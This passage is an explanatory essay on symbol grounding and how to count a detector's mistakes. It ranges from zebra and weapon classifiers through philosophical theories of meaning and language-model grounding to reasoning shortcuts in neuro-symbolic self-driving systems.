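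The system reports a grey rock as a zebra only if both detectors make a mistake. A striped tent really is striped, so the stripes detector is right to fire, and a mistake by the horse detector is enough to produce a false zebra. A thousand rocks would produce two or three false zebras, while a thousand striped tents would produce 45. The combined detector's false positive rate therefore depends on the objects it is shown, and a rate measured on rocks would not hold for striped tents.

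For the rocks, the combined error rate depends heavily on whether the two detectors make mistakes independently. If heavy shadow causes both to misclassify the same rocks, the rate can be as high as 5%, twenty times the figure in the table. Multiplying the two error rates assumes independence, which is doubtful when the detectors share cameras and lighting.

Two further problems are unrelated to the arithmetic. First, the definition is too broad. A horse in a striped blanket satisfies both detectors, and both are right, but it is not a zebra. Second, the horse detector may reject zebras. Harnad's filter keeps whatever features separate horses from the things people confuse with them, and if the training photographs included zebras labelled "not a horse", the absence of stripes is an excellent feature for recognizing horses. "Horse" in the definition therefore has to mean something like "horse-shaped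 animal", and the 95% has to come from tests on zebras. An engineer needs pictures of zebras to measure how good the zebra detector is, even though it can be built without them.

Computer-vision researchers ran into these difficulties when they built such detectors. In *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*, Jayaraman and Grauman (2014) use the same example, a zebra classifier made from detectors for "striped" and "four-legged". They found that the standard method is less accurate because the detectors are often wrong about new images. They gave the learning procedure statistics on how each detector tends to err, so that it could rely less on the poor ones, and this improved recognition on three image collections.

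### Purpose as a part of the definition

To ground "weapon" through a definition such as "an object that someone made to injure people", the system needs detectors for "object", "make", "injure" and "people", and a way of representing purpose. Purpose is the difficult part because, unlike a zebra's stripes, it is not a physical feature of the object. A dagger and a carving knife can have the same blade and handle, though a smith made one for fighting and the other for cutting meat.

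The word "purpose" can itself be grounded. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) explains how to teach the word "glee" by pointing to people who look and act gleeful and have reason to be, and then to people who don't. A teacher could do the same for "trying to hurt someone". A robot might learn every part of the definition of "weapon" this way and understand the word as well as Harnad's scheme allows. It could still fail to tell from a photograph whether the knife on the table is a weapon, because the photograph does not show what the smith made it for.

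Unlike the definition of "weapon", the definition of "zebra" also describes how to recognise one. Luc Steels gives examples of other words whose definitions don't do this in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). He writes that a pattern recogniser might identify a bottle of wine, but could not tell that the wine is Bordeaux without reading the label or having an expert's palate. "Holy water" can never be grounded in perception, because the blessing leaves no trace in the water. A pistol is like the bottle, since its shape usually reveals what it is for. A chair leg that someone carries to a fight is more like holy water, since its shape doesn't reveal that it is a weapon.

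A classifier can get closer to an object's purpose by learning from what people do with it. In *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, Migimatsu and Bohg (2021) trained robot classifiers for predicates such as "the drawer is open" without labelling each image. Instead, they specified once what must be true before and after each of 172 actions. They could then automatically label any video of someone picking up a cup, since the cup is not in the hand at the start and is in the hand at the end. They estimated that labelling 132,853 videos took four working days this way, compared with 690 by hand. But the method works only for conditions that actions change, and they doubt that it could teach "the sky is blue". It would not help much with "weapon" either, because a knife is still a possible weapon after someone chops onions with it, and most weapons go years without injuring anyone.

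Engineers are likely to replace the definition with a list of shapes, such as pistol, rifle and dagger. The system then reports a weapon if any one of the detectors fires, so false alarms accumulate, whereas requiring every detector to fire, as with the zebras, loses true cases. If ten detectors each fire wrongly for 1% of harmless objects, and their errors are independent, the system flags about 9.6% of harmless objects. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list, which again means deciding whether kitchen knives count as weapons.

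### How few words need detectors

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues tried to find out how many words need detectors if others can be learned from definitions. They treated dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. They call a set of words a grounding set if a reader who knew those words could learn all the others from definitions alone, taking them in the right order.

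A set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. Suppose a dictionary defines "injure" as "harm" and "harm" as "injure". A reader who knows neither is on Harnad's merry-go-round and has to learn one of them some other way. The same is true of longer circles, because each word's definition depends on another word in the circle. If the reader knows a word from every circle, any words still unknown will include one whose definition the reader can already understand.

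The researchers first removed every word that no definition uses, and repeated this until there was nothing left to remove. The words that remain form the dictionary's "Kernel". They then looked for the smallest grounding set inside it:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Words in the Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
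| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

In each dictionary, fewer than 2% of the words are enough to define the rest. For the two larger dictionaries, the sets are only close to the smallest possible, because finding the smallest is computationally very hard. Every dictionary also has a huge number of different smallest sets, so no one list of words has to come first. This fits Harnad's remark in his 1990 paper that some words must be elementary, though he was not claiming that "horse" or "stripes" were.

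The counts rest on large simplifications. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as a bag of words, ignoring grammar and word order, so "a dog that bites a man" and "a man that bites a dog" would count as the same definition. They also treated knowing a word as all or nothing. With imperfect detectors, the length of the chain from the Kernel to a word matters, and some words in the Merriam-Webster dictionary are 14 definitions away. Human readers can correct a vague definition with common sense, but a program that only combines detector outputs carries the errors forward. Detectors for 1,396 words might in principle support the whole dictionary, but we can't tell from that how often the program would be right about "weapon".

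### A classifier for every word

Another line of work gives each word its own detector instead of searching for a minimal set. Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, review ten years of research on this model, which they helped develop. The model is trained on pictures of objects paired with phrases that people used to refer to them. If someone called an object "the red box", it becomes a positive example for "the", "red" and "box". The negative examples for each word are objects that people described without it.

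Each classifier takes the visual features of a new object and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits, so red(x) can be 0.8 instead of just true or false. To find "the red box" on a table, the program multiplies each object's scores for "red" and "box" and chooses the object with the highest product. The zebra example uses the same calculation. Kennington and Schlangen acknowledge that combining words in a principled way is difficult because each word's classifier is trained largely on its own. For example, "red" describes slightly different colours in "red wine" and "red hair".

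A safety rule also depends on whether anything matches the word at all, which choosing the highest score cannot establish. If asked for "the weapon" in a kitchen that contains only a rolling pin and a teapot, the program would probably choose the rolling pin, because one of them has to score highest. That is reasonable when a person has referred to something and the listener has to work out what. The household robot has to decide whether there is a weapon at all, so it needs a cut-off and a known error rate.

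The model can also include definitions. In a version Schlangen outlined in 2020, each word has a file that can hold a classifier, a definition and facts about how people use the word in text. The file for "zebra" might begin with "like a horse with stripes" and gain a classifier later, when pictures become available. A file for "weapon" could hold both a detector for familiar shapes and a statement about purpose, but somebody would still have to decide which takes priority when the two conflict.

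Kennington and Schlangen also tried combining the classifiers with a small language model. For each word, they trained a classifier on 100 pictures of its referents and 300 other pictures, then multiplied the classifier's weights by the numbers the language model uses to represent the word. The score rose from 0.78 to 0.81 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 0.49 to 0.56 on a test of drawing inferences from sentences. Adding the numbers instead of multiplying them made both scores worse. Both tests use only text, so the result suggests that pictures can help a model with language but doesn't show whether the model would recognise a red box.

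### Who supplied the meaning?

All these detectors learn from examples that people chose and named. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi hold that this disqualifies the detectors as solutions. *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) sets out their "zero semantical commitment condition", under which an artificial agent may not start with any meanings built in or receive any from someone who already has them. It may have sensors, algorithms and other resources, provided that none of these already contains meaning.

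Taddeo and Floridi tested Harnad's proposal by imagining a robot called PERC, which has a camera and a neural network and is supposed to form the category "four-legged animal". If the network learns from labelled examples, someone who already understands the category has to select the examples and correct the answers. If it looks for patterns without labels, its designers still have to build in preferences for some patterns over others, and someone has to check whether the groups it finds make sense. Pictures of white horses do not determine whether the network should group them by their four legs or their white coats. PERC could therefore succeed only with help from people who already knew the answer. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that every one broke their condition that a system must not start with meanings or be given them from outside.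 They did not deny that such systems could work as technology.

Steels accepted much of this criticism. He pointed out that robots had been linking words to objects since the early 1970s, when Shakey could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid. But Shakey's programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and written it into the program. He thought learning from labelled examples was still not enough, because people chose the examples and the words. He argued that a real solution needed robots that form their own categories and invent their own words.

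His team therefore had robots play a guessing game with coloured samples on a table. The robots began with no colour categories or vocabulary. One robot chose a sample and looked for a colour category that fitted only that sample, creating a new one if necessary. It then named the category with an invented word such as "wabado". The other robot pointed to the sample it thought the word meant. Both robots strengthened the link between the word and the category if the guess was right, and weakened it if the guess was wrong. In a population of 20 agents, successful words spread, the agents' colour categories became more alike, and communication became nearly perfect. Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved on the strength of such experiments.

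The robots developed their own words for colours, which PERC could not do. But the researchers supplied the game, the goal of cooperating and the procedure for pointing, so Müller asked whose success it was. He also objected to the condition itself, arguing that using a symbol correctly is a kind of success and that nothing can succeed without a goal. If designers give the agent a goal, they break the condition, and if they do not, the agent is no better off than a sunflower turning towards the sun. Müller thought this dilemma also defeated Taddeo and Floridi's later solution, in which symbols get their meaning from the internal states that accompany a machine's actions.

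His objection is persuasive because the condition rules out so much. Taddeo and Floridi accept that a child learns to talk with an inborn aptitude and help from adults who already speak. They deny an artificial agent the same help because they want to know how meaning could arise from nothing. That question is legitimate, but a machine that failed their test could still be as well grounded as a child who learned "horse" from her father.

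For a safety rule, Ana's parents need the opposite of this condition. A robot that developed its own categories from its own needs might group knives with wet floors, since both can damage it. The parents also can't rely on how Steels's robots correct their errors. In his example, a guest asks for the wine and gets the vinegar, both people learn something, and the next request goes better. If someone asks for a toy and the robot hands over a knife, the correction comes too late, so somebody has to count the detector's mistakes before it enters the house.

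## What makes a detector's output a mistake

To count a detector's mistakes, a tester has to know what its output should mean. This looks easy for a gun detector, because it displays the word "gun". The cells in a frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving things have no such label. When they fire, the frog snaps. It usually catches a fly, but it also snaps at a lead pellet if an experimenter flicks one past.

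Suppose a frog snaps at 80 flies and 20 pellets. Its detector has made 20 mistakes if it means "fly", but none if it means "small dark moving thing", because the pellets are also small, dark and moving. The frog is the same in both cases, so something other than the frog must determine which count is correct.

### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory of meaning, an internal state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, so the theory implies that it means "fly or pellet". The frog can then never be wrong, because the state represents anything that sets off the detector. Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty in 1984, and philosophers call it the disjunction problem, after the "or".

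The simple theory also gives wrong results even when nobody makes a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a man hears a friend talk about a childhood dog and thinks of his own childhood cat. The theory implies that his thought is about "cats or talk of dogs".

One repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes a fox that someone mistakes for a dog in fog, but not the pellets that the frog snaps at in broad daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* also reports Fodor's objection that the repair doesn't explain why a state that means "dog" in good light should keep that meaning in bad light, where foxes also trigger it, rather than change to mean "dog or fox".

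### What the detector was selected for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On the most popular philosophical account, an organ's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, even if it can no longer do so. Several philosophers explain meaning in the same way. They hold that a detector's output means whatever the detector has the function of detecting, and that the output is a mistake when the detector fires and that thing is absent.

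Fred Dretske began with indication. One event indicates another if, under suitable background conditions, the first never happens without the second. In a street where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates a visitor. If the neighbours start making their doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, a ringing bell no longer indicates a visitor. Dretske proposed that a state represents what evolution or learning recruited it to indicate. The state is a mistake when, after that process is over, it occurs without the thing it represents.

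Dretske then found a problem with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria cannot live in oxygen-rich water, and they contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This looks like a mistake about where the sediment is. But we could also describe the magnets' function as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and then the magnets worked correctly. Natural selection is consistent with both descriptions, because the bacteria reached the sediment only by following the field.

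Dretske answered by requiring that the animal be able to learn. If it can keep finding new ways to recognise the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearby signals that its internal state could mean instead. Barry Loewer replied that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is fixed after all. The requirement also implies that senses an animal is born with can never misrepresent anything. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content.

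Ruth Millikan looked instead at what uses the signal. The frog's machinery for snapping and swallowing uses it, and the signal helped the frog's ancestors only when there was something to eat. So the signal means something like "food", and it is wrong when a pellet triggers it. This is a better answer than Dretske's, but it still leaves several candidates for what a signal means. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* mentions a type of neuron whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People disagree about which of these it represents, but they are reluctant to accept that there is no answer.

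Fodor pressed the point with look-alikes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, some rabbits develop neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze, so they survive and multiply. But rabbits that freeze at anything resembling a dog would survive just as well. Millikan and Karen Neander replied that real dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes do not, so dogs explain the rabbits' survival. But Nicholas Agar's work suggests that if being eaten is what matters, the best explanation mentions predators of a certain kind, not dogs. Millikan and Neander's reply therefore explains why responding to a papier-mâché dog would be a mistake, but it doesn't settle whether responding to a wolf would be one.

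A theory of this kind also allows a detector to be wrong most of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that many false alarms can be worth tolerating when missing a predator means death. An alarm that is right once in 50 times may still be doing what evolution favoured it for.

### Fodor's alternative

Fodor wanted an account that did not depend on history. In his theory of asymmetric dependence, the frog's state means "fly" if it meets three conditions:

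1. It is a law that flies cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because flies do, and the reverse does not hold.
3. This dependence holds at each moment, and is not a matter of what came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating doesn't mean "food".

The frog seems to fit at first. Pellets set off its detector because they resemble flies. If flies stopped setting it off, pellets would stop too, but a frog that learned to ignore pellets could still snap at flies.

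But flies set off the detector only because they look small and dark. If all flies turned white, the frog would ignore them and keep snapping at small dark things. If small dark things stopped setting off the detector, flies would no longer set it off either. The link from flies therefore depends on the link from small dark things, and the theory gives the meaning "small dark moving thing" after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for dogs and the images they cast on the retina.

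Another difficulty is that an electrode in the brain could trigger the state whether or not flies ever had, which breaks the second condition. Critics also ask why the other causes should depend on flies at all, unless the state already means "fly". No proposal has won general agreement, and critics usually complain that each one assumes some of the meaning it is meant to explain.

### A gun-shaped toy

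A trained classifier's mistakes might seem easier to identify than a frog's, because engineers have a record of the classifier's training. That training closely resembles learning as Dretske describes it. In his account, a teacher trains a learner to respond to real dogs and not to foxes, stuffed dogs or papier-mâché ones. After the training ends, any response to a fox or a fake dog is a mistake.

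Fodor objected that the end of training makes no difference to what the learner would do. If it responds to a fox the day after training, it would have responded to the same fox the day before, so it may have learned "dog or fox" rather than "dog". A philosopher trying to explain meaning without assuming any can't reply that the teacher meant it to learn "dog", because that reply assumes the teacher's meaning. Engineers can ask the teacher, but they still have to decide whether to judge a detector by what "gun" means to the people who labelled the photographs, to the designer, or to everyone who uses the word.

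The choice changes the error count. Say a tester shows a gun detector 100 gun-shaped toys, of which 30 are realistic replicas and 70 are bright plastic. It flags 28 of the replicas and 32 of the plastic toys. The annotators went by shape, so by their rule every toy is a gun. The designer wanted to find things that fire bullets, which none of the toys do. Most people, in a survey, call the replicas guns but not the plastic toys. (All of this is invented.)

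| Standard | Toys that count as guns | Missed guns | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Designer's intention | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Most people's use of the word | 30 | 2 | 32 | 34 |

Retraining the detector to flag every toy would reduce its errors to 0 if they are counted against the labels, but raise them to 100 if they are counted against what the designer intended.

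Each of these standards has problems. If an annotator accidentally labels a teapot "gun", then the teapot is a gun according to the labels. For a photograph that nobody has labelled, the tester has to work out what the annotators would have decided, which depends on their instructions and therefore on somebody's intention. The designer may never have considered whether toy guns count. Ordinary usage varies with the occasion. A child may call a toy a gun when she asks for one for her birthday, while a witness may tell the police, "It wasn't a gun, it was a toy."

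Selection-based theories seem to imply that a detector's output represents the annotators' labels rather than guns. Training adjusts a network to match what the annotators decided, and guns affect the result only through those decisions. The bacteria raised the same problem, with the magnetic field corresponding to the labels and the sediment to guns. If the training photographs included no toys, "gun" and "gun-shaped thing" fit the detector's history equally well. Adding photographs of toys labelled "not a gun" would distinguish the two, as pellets would have distinguished the corresponding interpretations for frogs if enough of their ancestors had choked on them.

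For a safety rule, though, the standard should be what the people who rely on the rule mean by it. If Ana's parents want to keep her away from anything that can fire a bullet, the detector makes 60 errors on these toys, even if it has learned exactly what its annotators taught it.

### Language models

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in large amounts of text. They represent each piece as a vector, a long list of numbers. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how such vectors could be about dogs or rainstorms rather than just other vectors. They call this the vector grounding problem.

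Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two castaways on neighbouring islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Its messages may look sensible, but it has never seen a coconut, so it is hard to believe that its word "coconut" is about coconuts.

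Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding". A word can be connected to things in the world, to sights and movements stored in the same system, to other words, to what another speaker takes it to mean, or to facts in a database. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, answers the question. The others, including the link to sensory representations that Harnad proposed, connect one representation with another. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts this conclusion but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

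Mollo and Millière set two requirements for referential grounding, both familiar from Dretske. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of being selected for carrying that information. They think language models can meet the first requirement indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote the text the models are trained on. Similarly, most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

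Their main argument for the second requirement concerns the training that follows text prediction. Judges see pairs of answers and pick the more truthful one, and engineers adjust the model to make such answers more likely. The adjustment preserves internal states that help the model produce true answers. Those states thereby acquire the function of tracking facts, so a false answer is a mistake by a standard that depends on the world.

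The toy gun example shows the problem with this argument, which is that judges can only pick the answer they believe is true. If they share a false belief, the training favours the false answer, so the states may have the function of tracking what judges believe. Mollo and Millière's more tentative argument avoids this objection because it concerns models that learn only to predict legal moves in a board game, where the rules determine what is correct. These models develop internal states that track the position on the board, and changing those states changes the moves they predict. However, whether something is a weapon is much more like a fact that judges argue about than like a position on a board.

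### Borrowed meaning

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, by Luciano Floridi and two co-authors, argues that any connection between a model's states and the world comes from the people who wrote its training text. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" but doesn't learn the fact itself. Readers supply meaning again when they interpret the output.

Floridi and his co-authors also propose a standard for mistakes. Take a person with a question, h. Let P_human(h) be the set of statements that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set of statements that readers would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound if the first set contains everything in the second:

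P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Any claim that the reliable sources don't support counts as a hallucination, whether or not it is true. By this standard, a customer-service chatbot that correctly explains how to write some Python code has hallucinated, because its company's documents contain nothing about Python. An answer that repeats an error from the reliable sources doesn't count as a hallucination. A tester who counted false statements would therefore get a different number.

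Mollo and Millière accept that language models depend on people, but they deny that this matters, because how a state came to have its meaning is a separate question from whether it has any. They do concede that text-only models differ substantially from people, who learn about only some things through other people, while the models learn about everything that way.

Floridi and his co-authors extend their argument to cameras and robots, saying that these process digital representations and have no experience of the world. This argument seems to me too strong, since the human eye also sends the brain signals rather than the objects themselves. They rely on a difference between processing signals and experiencing things, which brings back Searle's view that meaning requires consciousness. They acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether richer contact with the world could ever be enough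 to ground symbols.

### The same shape in different data

A different line of evidence suggests that text carries a good deal of information about the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews studies that compare how separately trained systems arrange the same items. In a text model, the vector for "cat" is close to "kitten" and far from "truck". Researchers measure all these distances in a text model, do the same for pictures in a vision model, and check whether the two patterns match.

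The distances between words in a language model often correspond to the distances between pictures of what they name in a vision model. Aho and colleagues gave a program two new words and two new pictures, and had it choose the pairing that best matched the distances to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% by chance. Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model's categories to words without using any paired examples. Their method correctly classified 51.1% of the pictures in a standard set of ten categories, compared with 10% by chance. Some of the other evidence is weak. In a study of brain activity during stories, the correlation with the better of two language models was only about 0.09.

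If text alone produces the same arrangement of vectors as pictures, it is harder to argue that a text model has learned only how people talk. But Ramidi and Scharp reject the stronger claim that the shared pattern reveals a fundamental level of reality. The pattern might come from the methods that produce the vectors, from human brains, or from the fact that all the data comes from Earth.

A shared pattern also does not establish what a word refers to. It means that "pistol" has similar relations to its neighbours in both systems, but two maps can match without anyone knowing which town they show. A toy pistol is likely to lie close to a real one in both text and pictures, so we could not use the match to decide whether calling the toy a gun is a mistake.

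### Attention heads that link words to scenes

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026), Wu, Ma and colleagues looked inside models for the link between a word and a scene. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of adults talking with children, which include scene notes such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech. "Book" in the notes and "book" in speech were as different to the model as "book" and "horse", so it had to learn any connection between the two uses of "book".

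The researchers tested 100 common nouns in ten contexts each. The model had to predict a spoken word, such as "book" after "I love this". In a matching context the notes mentioned a book, and in a mismatched context they mentioned something else, such as a toy. The researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word, so lower is better. As training went on, surprisal kept falling in matching contexts but levelled off early in mismatched ones. How often the two codes had appeared together explained less and less of this difference. An older type of network, the LSTM, hardly showed the effect.

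The researchers traced it to attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. They picked out heads that sent at least 30% of their measured influence from the scene word to the position just before the spoken one, and then switched them off:

| Condition, after 20,000 training steps | Average surprisal |
|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 4.77 |
| Same number of random heads switched off | 4.76 |
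| Linking heads switched off | 5.62 |

The network had fewer than seven linking heads on average, in its middle layers. If surprisal was measured with natural logarithms, as is usual in this field, switching these heads off cut the typical probability of the right word by more than half. When photographs replaced the notes, switching off the most strictly selected heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

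This is good evidence that particular parts of the network carry information from the scene to the word. But in the main experiment, the "scene" consists of words that a transcriber typed, and Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be seen as a study of how models connect symbols to each other. The photographs come closer to reference, though Floridi and his colleagues dismiss an image as one more representation. Wu and colleagues also found similar heads in a full-sized model that takes images, but did not test how that model performs without them.

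The choice of mismatches is the more important limit for the disjunction problem. Replacing a book with a toy shows that the model can use the difference between them. To find out whether its word means "book" or "book-shaped thing", the researchers would have to show it a box that looks like a book.

In a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and movements. Some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot bring about the right result. Success at a task is a better basis for reference than a judge's opinion, because a robot that reaches for a cup that isn't there will fail to pick one up. In Mollo and Millière's view, a camera or a body would not be enough without this kind of training history.

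They add that a model's states may be about the world and still not match human concepts. A robot could have a state that represents objects people snatch away from it, which would cover both kitchen knives and wedding cakes. That state would be grounded, but not in any category used in the rule about weapons.

### Grounding by degrees

So far, the dispute has been about whether a system is grounded or not. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace this with an audit. Before starting, the tester declares the setting, the kind of meaning at issue, the disturbances the system should withstand, and the range of situations for comparison. For a robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl", these might be a particular kitchen, real objects, typing errors and poor light, and a set of kitchens it has not seen before. The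 tester then checks five things:

| Criterion | Question for the robot |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the links from words to things operate inside the robot, and did it learn them? |
| Preservation | Do single words such as "red" keep their intended meaning? |
| Faithfulness | Does it pick out what the speaker meant, and did training favour the responsible mechanism because it led to success? |
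| Robustness | Do small disturbances cause only small changes in meaning? |
| Compositionality | Can it combine familiar words in a new command, such as "the red mug behind the bowl"? |

Faithfulness has a causal part that a tester can measure. If M is some mechanism in the robot, its effect is:

Pr(success with M on) − Pr(success with M off)

The tester averages this over the test situations and requires the average to reach a minimum. Wu and colleagues' experiment is similar but uses surprisal instead of success. A lookup table could match every intended meaning in a test and still fail, because nobody trained it to succeed at anything.

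Quigley and Maynard conclude that language models do fairly well on tasks within language but have no history of selection for success in the world unless they interact with it. Mollo and Millière would disagree, because they think judges' preferences can supply that history.

This kind of test requires the tester to write down the intended meanings of a detector's labels first. Anyone auditing a gun detector would have to say whether a toy gun is a gun before counting errors, and could list toy guns among the things likely to confuse the detector. The test does not solve the disjunction problem, because the tester has to supply the intended meanings.

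Another graded definition, from discussions of AI alignment, counts a symbol as grounded to the extent that an observer can use it as evidence for the thing it refers to, across a wide variety of environments. The system's history is irrelevant. A thermometer is poorly grounded by this definition, because its reading no longer gives the temperature of the room if someone leaves it in the sun or puts it in the fridge. A meteorologist who wants to know the temperature would notice the problem and move the thermometer or find another.

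The definition is awkward when an off-duty meteorologist guesses the temperature carelessly. The guess is poor evidence, but the meteorologist understands temperature as well as ever. One remedy is to ask how reliable the guess would be if the meteorologist cared. Another is to test the meteorologist's wider knowledge, such as what sunlight does to thermometers. Both remedies help little with a gun detector, because carelessness doesn't explain its errors and it has no other information about guns.

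The definition relates a symbol to one particular thing, so an observer can apply it to the same symbol and several things in turn. The frog's snap is good evidence of a fly when the frog is beside a pond and poor evidence of one in a laboratory where someone is flicking pellets, but in both places it is excellent evidence of something small, dark and moving. Similarly, a gun detector's alarm can be strong evidence of a gun-shaped object but weak evidence of a gun, and a guard needs to know how strong it is for each.

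## A driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights

A tester needs labelled objects to measure how well a gun detector's alarm indicates a gun. But engineers train some AI systems with labels only for the final decision, such as whether a car should stop, and rely on training to produce detectors for "pedestrian" and "red light". A car trained this way can make every decision correctly even if its "red light" detector also responds to pedestrians.

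### Learning from stop and go

These systems are neuro-symbolic, which means that they combine a neural network with logical rules. The network takes an image and gives a probability for each of several concepts, which are predicates such as "there is a pedestrian". A rule then turns the concepts into a decision. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the research, use a simple rule for a self-driving car:

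stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.9 for a red light. If the system treats these as independent, the chance that both are absent is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. In general, with p for the pedestrian and r for the red light:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If the correct decision is "stop", training adjusts the network to increase P(stop). Raising either p or r does this, whatever the image shows. Once r reaches 1, P(stop) is also 1, and p no longer affects it.

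Engineers accept this because labeling concepts takes a lot of work. Someone would have to mark every pedestrian and red light in the images, whereas the decision needs only one label per image.

### Twenty-seven ways to decide perfectly

An image can show an empty road, a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both. Suppose that training covers all four cases and that the network always gives the same report in the same case. The network has to report an empty road as empty, because any other report leads to "stop". In each of the other three cases, it can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, since all three reports lead to "stop". The number of assignments that give perfect decisions is therefore:

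1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Only one of these assignments is the intended one. The other 26 are reasoning shortcuts, which give the concepts the wrong meanings but still produce the right answers. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) derived the general formula, in which a decision that follows from n combinations of concepts contributes a factor of nⁿ. Here that gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27. More images would not help, because all 27 assignments fit every possible case.

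The assignments differ greatly in how well the network detects pedestrians. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, of which 700 show an empty road, 200 a red light only, 80 a pedestrian only and 20 both. (These numbers are invented.) Four of the 27 assignments would give these results:

| What the network reports | Correct decisions | Pedestrians detected | False reports of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
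| What is there | 100% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| "Red light" for a pedestrian, a red light or both | 100% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Pedestrians and red lights swapped | 100% | 20 of 100 | 200 of 900 |
| "Both" for a pedestrian, a red light or both | 100% | 100 of 100 | 200 of 900 |

Sensitivity for pedestrians can be anywhere from 0% to 100% without changing any decisions. Perfect decisions limit the false positive rate, because the network can't classify an empty road as containing a pedestrian. In this test the rate can't exceed 200 in 900, or about 22%.

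In the second row, the output named "red light" responds to either a pedestrian or a red light. This is the disjunction problem again, except that here the designers chose the name before training and may assume the output matches it.

### The same network in an ambulance

This confusion matters when someone reuses the network with a different rule, though not if the car only has to stop and go correctly under the original one. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian.

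When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network in the second row of the table outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian". The ambulance is on an emergency call, so the new rule allows it to ignore the red light, and it drives at the pedestrian.

The same counting method shows how common this failure is among the 27 assignments. The ambulance stops if the network's report includes a pedestrian, as two of the three possible reports do. Two cases include a pedestrian, and the report for a red light alone can be any of the three, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 assignments are safe for pedestrians. The other 15 make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one case. Of the 12 safe assignments, 8 make it stop needlessly at red lights and 4 always give the right decision. These counts are not probabilities, since training may favour some assignments over others.

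A household robot could fail in the same way. Suppose its rule is to refuse to hand Ana weapons and medicines, but her parents label only which objects it may hand her. Its "medicine" detector may then also respond to knives. If her parents later allow medicine when Ana has a fever, the robot could hand her a knife.

Shortcuts also make explanations unreliable. If the car in the second row stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would cite a red light. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be unreliable too if it relied on the network's own "pedestrian" output, because the network confuses pedestrians with red lights.

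### Four causes

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues say the number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the training data, the range of networks that training can produce, and the loss, which is the quantity that training is designed to reduce.

A rule that gives every combination of concepts its own label leaves no room for shortcuts, but most useful rules give many combinations the same label because many different scenes call for the same action. BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images that researchers use to test these models, has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no actions, which makes about two million combinations of concepts but at most 16 combinations of actions. By Marconato and colleagues' formula, the number of assignments that give perfect decisions has more than 900 digits.

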